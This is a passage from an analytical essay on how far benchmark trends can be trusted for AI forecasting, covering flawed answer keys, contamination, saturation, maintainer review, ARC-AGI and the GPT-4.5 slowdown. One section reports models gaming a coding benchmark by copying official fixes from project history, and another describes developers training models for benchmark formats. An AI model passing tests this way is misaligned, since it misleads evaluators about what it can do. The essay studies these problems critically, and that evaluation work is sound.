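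If the 82 tasks in OpenAI's audit had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required from each project's habits, or it may have remembered the answers. OpenAI would suspect memory, and the 31 successes it reported on near-impossible tasks support that, but nobody has measured how many passes came from each.

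The later scores also undercut OpenAI's remark that progress on the benchmark had slowed. The record rose by 6 points in the six months before the announcement and by 16 points in the six or seven months after it. A forecaster who had assumed the slowdown marked a limit would have badly underestimated the later scores, whether or not the models' underlying ability had improved.

### What wrong answer keys do to a curve

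Suppose 10% of the answers that a benchmark counts as correct are wrong, and models never match the wrong ones. A model that can answer a fraction *a* of the questions will then score 0.9 × *a*. In the table, the fraction of questions that models can't answer, 1 − *a*, halves with each generation.

| Generation | Questions the model can answer | Score | Apparent failures | Fall in apparent failures |
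| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 55% | |
| 2 | 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 78.8% | 21.3% | 35% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 26% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 87.2% | 12.8% | 18% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 88.6% | 11.4% | 11% |

Ability improves at the same rate throughout, with failures halving each time, but the score seems to level off near 90%. Someone who fitted a curve to the scores would correctly find a ceiling, but might attribute it to the models rather than to errors in the answer key. These errors act like the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, except that a careful audit can remove them.

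The ceiling also affects how to interpret a small gain. When the SWE-bench Verified record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, failures fell by about a quarter. If 84% had been the highest possible score, failures on the fair tasks would have fallen by about two thirds.

Faults in a benchmark rarely all bias scores in the same direction. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If every broken task were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 70%, which is below the 80.3% that models reached. Some broken tasks are instead too easy to pass because their tests accept an incomplete fix, and human reviewers found this fault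 in 9.4% of the benchmark. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks to be unsolvable as written.

Wrong answer keys are a particular danger in very hard tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it because models were saturating older tests. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key always passes this filter. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the others. The filter keeps the 5 bad questions and 19 good ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. Expert reviewers can then remove only the errors they notice.

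In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's makers estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in October 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new set. HLE-Diamond should have a higher ceiling, but its scores can't simply extend a trend line of HLE scores.

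### Contamination, and fresh copies of old tests

Contamination raises scores, but its effect on how fast they rise depends on whether it is growing. A model that solves 60% of tasks by skill and remembers the answers to 20% of the rest would score 68%. A later model that solves 90% by skill and remembers 20% of the rest would score 92%. Skill has risen by 30 points and the score by only 24, so constant contamination makes progress look slower than it is. But if skill stays at 60% while the remembered share of the rest grows from zero to 50%, the score still rises from 60% to 80%.

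Researchers can measure contamination by writing a new version of an old test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a grade school math test. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. The best models of the time lost little or nothing, so contamination had distorted comparisons between models much more than the record score.

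The problem seems worse for programming tests. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of short problems. One of them was HumanEval, which OpenAI had used for its GPT-4 forecast. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training text than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Those gaps probably overstate the role of memory, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code are also likely to be easy.

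### Saturation, gaming and selective reporting

Even with a perfect answer key, scores rise more slowly as they near 100%. In the table above, the share of questions that models can answer rises by 25 points between the first two generations and by about 1.5 points between the last two, though the failure rate halves both times. Differences between models also become too small to interpret. The three best models on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, a spread of four tasks. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models for this reason. Also in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions, because models had saturated it.

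Whether a test is saturated can depend on how it is scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. A plateau near the maximum score therefore doesn't prove that models have nothing left to improve, even on simple material.

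A model can also pass the tests without doing the task. An open-source project's history often contains the official fix, and a model with access to that history can copy it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after catching some models doing this. To prevent it, Epoch AI deletes all project history after the date of the bug report and blocks internet access. Gaming the tests makes forecasting harder because more capable models are also better at finding the shortcut. Scores can therefore rise smoothly with scale and look like ordinary improvement in programming, then drop suddenly when the loophole is closed.

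Developers also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there leading up to Llama 4's release. If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. If every developer always published only its highest rating, the whole curve would be too high, but its slope wouldn't change. If the practice spreads over time, the curve becomes steeper.

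The companies' own benchmarks are even harder to assess. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual checks, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be especially useful for studying trends, because researchers could recalculate old results on the fair tasks alone. OpenAI has not published task-by-task labels from either of its audits, so nobody else can recalculate results this way for SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro.

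### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a benchmark with none of these faults would face the problem of construct validity. Its score would show only how often a model's code passes tests, while an employer cares whether the code is good enough to use.

METR measured the gap directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) without knowing who or what had written them. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

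Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the automated score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score. Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some failed to fix the bug or broke something else.

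Extrapolation depends on how fast scores rise as well as how high they are, and the evidence on the rate is weak. The maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated one, but the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that held the record when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The study stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can't show how many of Claude Opus 5's solutions, which cover 97% of the problems, would satisfy a maintainer.

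A newer benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), builds the maintainer's standard into the score. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Others require what a good programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted, which makes a memorised fix less useful.

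Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% in October 2026, a few weeks after models passed 96% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The tasks are both larger and more strictly graded, so the gap between 97% and 45% can't be attributed to stricter grading alone.

Changing the test also changes how far apart the models appear. The eight models that Cognition lists for both versions scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Cognition sells its own coding agent and keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing the answer keys.

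Benchmarks outside programming have the same weakness. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a reported difference was larger than chance alone would produce.

### The case for a common factor

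Defenders of benchmark trends can fairly reply that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even though each test has its own defects. A wrong answer key in a chemistry exam can't explain a high score in programming. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of about 100 public models on a set of standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for roughly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on the correlation between benchmarks.

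The reply relies on averaging, which reduces errors only if they are independent. If ten benchmarks each have an independent error of about 5 points, the error in their average is only about 1.6 points. But if every developer prepares its models for the same kinds of test, all the scores rise together, and averaging does not remove the distortion. Developers can do this without cheating or contamination, for instance by adding many multiple-choice questions and worked mathematics problems to the training text.

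Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested that possibility in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). On both MMLU and GSM8K, newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to each test, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Larger models still did better than smaller ones.

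So the common factor appears to have two parts. One grows with scale and remains when all the models get equal preparation. The other is familiarity with the kinds of task that benchmarks use, which has increased over time and looks like ability on a chart of scores by date. The experiment covered two tests and models that are now old, so the balance between the two parts may have changed since.

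Tests that developers can't prepare for directly would give a clearer answer. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its overall index on benchmarks with private questions or answers. FrontierCode's two versions also offer a small check. They ranked the eight models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (where 1 is identical), though SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. One company wrote both versions with much the same method, so some agreement was to be expected.

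METR's maintainers provide a different kind of evidence because they read the code they judged, and the models had not been trained specifically for their approval. They also saw newer models improve, though perhaps more slowly than the automated scores suggested. Training for the tests is therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise in programming scores. The real rate of improvement is much less certain, and a forecast several years ahead depends on that rate more than on anything else.

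## ARC-AGI: puzzles meant to resist scale

Developers who know a programming test can train a model for the skill it measures. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which such training was supposed to help little. Over the next five years, language models grew enormously, but their scores on the puzzles barely improved. Then, between December 2024 and November 2026, AI systems reached near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 and two harder successors. The years of flat scores had looked like good evidence of a limit to scaling, so the case shows how poorly a plateau can predict later progress.

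### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score is then poor evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition, which ARC Prize quotes on its website, accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it has had) and how much the new tasks differ from those it has seen. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The first is more intelligent by this definition,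 although a test of playing strength would rate them equal.

Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize foundation in 2024 to run the tests and award prizes. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that learns as efficiently as people do. By this definition, more training could lower a model's loss and raise its benchmark scores without making it more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that loss is not intelligence, but Chollet also provided a test.

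### From coloured grids to games without rules

Each puzzle in the first version shows several pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, then one more "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing "after". The rules range from counting objects to continuing a line that bounces off edges, according to Dynamically Typed's *Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. In a bouncing puzzle, each "before" grid might contain a short diagonal line, and each "after" grid the same line extended until it hits a wall and rebounds, a rule most people see at once.

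The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Solving the puzzles requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. It doesn't require language or facts about the world. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help, and each gives too few examples for statistical learning from scratch.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but required longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

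ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of actions the player takes. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is:

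Score = (h/a)^2

An AI that uses as many actions as the person scores 100%, one that uses twice as many scores 25%, and one that uses five times as many scores 4%. The foundation stops the attempt at five times. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. An AI that uses fewer actions than the person earns only a little extra credit, and no game can score above 100%.

Squaring makes progress look more abrupt. If an AI goes from taking four times as many actions as a human to twice as many, and then to the same number, its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%, even though it halved its actions each time. This probably explains little of the rise in scores, because ARC Prize has found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

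The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only games that some people had solved. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level. A typical person would not solve all the games.

### Five flat years, then a jump

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Similar programs dominated for the next three years. During the 2024 competition, the record rose from 33% to 55.5%, largely through test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own parameters on a puzzle's examples before answering. Extra computing power made little difference. ARC Prize (2024) ran a second leaderboard that allowed large commercial language models and a thousand times the computing budget, and scores there stayed close to those in the main competition.

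In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%. OpenAI had trained o3, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts o3's cost at about $4,500 per puzzle, compared with about $12 for the later GPT-5.2.

The best score by any method rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% by mid-2024, or about three points a year. A straight-line forecast from those two scores would have predicted 75% in 2037. But o3 passed 75% by the end of 2024, though it used far more computing power than the competition allowed.

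A forecast based on ordinary language models would have been even further off. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* listed scores on the first version of ARC-AGI of 5.5% for Grok 3 without reasoning and 4.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. A straight line from zero in 2019 to 5.5% in 2025 would not reach 75% until the 2090s.

Both lines fail because developers changed the method. A narrower prediction, that pre-training alone would not solve the puzzles, held up well. According to the foundation's report, the newest models as of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning. Scores had risen steeply over time, but hardly at all with more pre-training. Sceptics correctly expected larger models of the same kind to fail, but they could not predict from this when a different kind would succeed.

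ARC-AGI-2 put scores back near zero. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 on its medium setting scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second, where the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Grok 3, without reasoning | 0.0% | $0.14 |
| June 2025 | o3, high setting | 6.5% | $0.83 |
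| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 37.6% | $2.20 |

By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

Extrapolation worked better here once reasoning models began to score above the noise, though it would not have been possible from the 2024 scores. Between June and December 2025, the odds of the best commercial model solving a puzzle (its successes divided by its failures) rose about 6.4-fold, from 0.09 to 0.60. Another rise of the same size would have given 79% in June 2026, 10 points below the actual figure. This calculation uses only two points and was made in hindsight, so it shows only that the rise was not wildly irregular.

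### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

Much of the later rise depends on what information a model retains between moves. ARC Prize's standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

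| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% in its account of the results the foundation released on 4 December. Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with either score.

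The adapted setup came from a complaint by OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that setups built for the benchmark were off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without the adapted setup.

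That distinction is sensible, because custom software can raise a score without making the model better at unfamiliar tasks. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build software around models using three of the public games. With this software, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. NVIDIA (2026) later raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an elaborate agent system, but only on the 25 public games. Those are easier than the private ones, and the foundation has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

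Memory also changes how much extra thinking helps. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% on the adapted one. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, it seems to have spent much of its thinking recovering what it had already worked out. A forecaster who plotted a standard score from July next to an adapted one from September would therefore overstate how much the models themselves had improved.

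### The case that the ability is real

The simplest interpretation of these results is that pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference compute together produced the ability Chollet set out to detect. ARC Prize largely accepts this. ARC Prize (2025) described reasoning systems as comparable in importance to the invention of language models, and the foundation's 2026 report credits them with the first non-zero "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

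GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote each game's mechanics as short logical rules in its own notation, then used them to plan. ARC Prize had expected people to use fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It called Astra a "step-function change" in ability but said Astra is not artificial general intelligence.

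However, the score counts only moves within the game, while Chollet's definition also accounts for everything a system practised beforehand. Astra may have needed fewer moves than a person partly because it had far more relevant practice, and there is no way to tell from the score how much that practice helped. Astra was also much more expensive than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize's human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted.

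The foundation also thinks the new ability has limits. In its view, reasoning models do well in fields where the underlying model already contains a lot of knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly. If that's right, pre-training still matters, because it supplies the knowledge that reasoning uses. Rapid progress on puzzles and programming would also be a poor basis for forecasting progress in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

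### The case that developers trained for the format

Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has a checkable answer, so a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, keep the correct solutions and train on the reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one the model has trained on. The foundation believes this happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

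Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the prompt included neither the benchmark's name nor the colour each number stood for. Gemini's written reasoning still correctly identified green as 3 and magenta as 6. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but, like OpenAI's contamination test on SWE-bench Verified, it doesn't show how many points the exposure added.

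Practice can greatly raise the scores of small, specialised systems that are not candidates for general intelligence. The NVARC team scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which it trained on artificial puzzles and then adjusted during the test. A paper that won an ARC Prize award in 2025 described a network with 7 million parameters, tiny even by 2018 standards, that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

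Their success raises a problem of construct validity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. A better test of understanding would check what else a model can do with a rule it has apparently learned. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications.

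Training for the format is a weaker explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less. But a developer could build thousands of other wordless grid games and train on those. The foundation tries to discount such preparation "to the extent possible", but it is hard to detect.

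Comparing scores across versions gives some indication of how general the ability is. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn new tasks, we would expect models with similar scores on it to score closer together on ARC-AGI-3's games. Differences in memory settings probably account for some of the gap, as OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 suggests, but a high score on the puzzles clearly did not guarantee competence at exploring.

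The 2026 competition makes it harder to credit any single cause. Entries ran on limited hardware without internet access, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, up from 24% the previous year. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, the top team reached 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards using an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. The system combined program writing, saved notes, reinforcement learning and many engineering improvements, and Frieder concludes that no one component was responsible. A scaling law for a single model could not have forecast the result of this combination.

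### A new gap with each version

ARC Prize regards its tests as a series that measures the remaining gap between AI and people. Each time models closed one gap, the next version exposed another, first in longer chains of reasoning, then in exploration without instructions. Defenders of this view can point out that the gaps were real, since models that could solve hard grid puzzles failed at simple games that some untrained people finished in minutes.

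But designers choose each new test because current models fail it, so the low scores at launch are partly a result of selection, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam. A low first score shows that the designers found a weakness, but not how general it is or how long it will last.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. While ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out a new game during its first attempt, EBR-bench tests whether it gets better over many attempts by learning from its mistakes, which is closer to how people become good at a job. Epoch AI saw little evidence that models improved this way.

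That result fits Chollet's definition well, since the definition is about improving with experience. It also limits what one can infer from ARC-AGI-3, where a model can succeed by reasoning quickly within a single game and retain nothing afterwards. However, Epoch AI published the EBR-bench result in July, two months before GPT-6 Astra and four months before Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 7.8% to 99.9% in the same two months, so the EBR-bench result is weak evidence about the newest models.

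The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Models will probably score badly at first, but that would be a poor basis for a long-range forecast. Models took five years to beat the first version, about fifteen months to beat the second, and about six months to beat the third.

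## GPT-4.5 and reasoning models: the change of trend in 2024

AI systems began to solve the ARC puzzles once developers trained them to reason at length. The same change of method sped up progress on broader measures of ability. In 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast as before. Late that year, news outlets reported that larger pre-training runs were giving disappointing results, and some critics concluded that progress was about to stall. The reports were largely accurate about pre-training, but they were a poor guide to how capable the next models would be.

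### The slowdown reports

In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg then reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes.

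Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December, he explained that compute keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared its text to a fossil fuel and said that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He listed agents, artificial training data and inference compute as possible successors, and did not predict that progress would end.

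Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, read the reports as proof that language models had reached diminishing returns. He had warned in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and now argued that scaling laws were only generalisations from past data and could stop holding at any time. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it wouldn't dominate the benchmarks. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Its launch figures compared the new model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model:

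| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and did far better than o3-mini on factual questions. But o3-mini, though cheap, was well ahead in mathematics and programming. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives a simple account that fits this pattern: pre-training gives a model knowledge, and later training lets the model use it.

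### Did the loss law fail?

A scaling law can hold even when a new model disappoints, because the law may have predicted only a small gain. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote when GPT-4.5 came out that each 0.5 increase in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. From that starting point, the Chinchilla formula with its original constants predicts that ten times the compute will lower the loss by about 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the same increase from Chinchilla's compute. With the refitted constants, the predicted drop from GPT-4's compute is about 0.03.

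Small reductions in loss can still matter a great deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after pretraining and before any later training. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese outlet DoNews (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That difference raises the typical probability of the correct next token only from 37% to 40%, yet GPT-4 was clearly the more capable model.

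The same data suggest that GPT-4.5's pre-training went rather well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. The models in OpenAI's main line hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5's loss was far below theirs, which would not have happened if its training run had failed.

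OpenAI's chart is not a proper test of the scaling law, though, because it plots loss against date and OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Raschka asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the loss by itself. Most likely, the law held roughly as expected and users got less benefit from the lower loss than they had hoped for at that price.

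Loss had also become a worse guide to the finished model's capability. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but their ECI scores are 138 and 159. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly equal losses, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

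### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Any single benchmark is too hard for early models or too easy for later ones, so comparing GPT-4 with a model released three years later requires several benchmarks joined together. The ECI does this with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability (A) and each benchmark a difficulty (D) and a slope (s), and assumes that a model's score follows a logistic curve:

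Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Here are two invented benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and a hard one with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2:

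| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 88% |

An old model that took only the easy test and scored 50% has an ability of 130, while a new model that took only the hard test and got the same score has an ability of 150. Epoch AI can compare the two because other models took both tests, and their results show how much harder the second one is. The method also works when the easy test is nearly saturated. Between abilities of 150 and 160, the easy test score barely changes, so nearly all the information comes from the hard test.

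According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index now draws on 37 benchmarks. Its units depend on the logistic assumption, under which a ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor (2.7 for the easy test above and 7.4 for the hard one). But each ten-point gain may not be an equal step in intelligence, so "twice as fast" refers only to the rate of gain in index points.

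### GPT-4.5 against its own trend

Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 an ECI of 137.6 (90% interval: 134.9 to 139.4). The reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). The intervals don't overlap, so o1's lead is unlikely to be due to differences in the tests used for each model.

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it:

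| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and last record-setting models | GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 |
| Number of models in the fit | 10 | 13 |
| Rise per year | 6 points | 14 points |
| Value of the line on 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| Value of the line on 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 |

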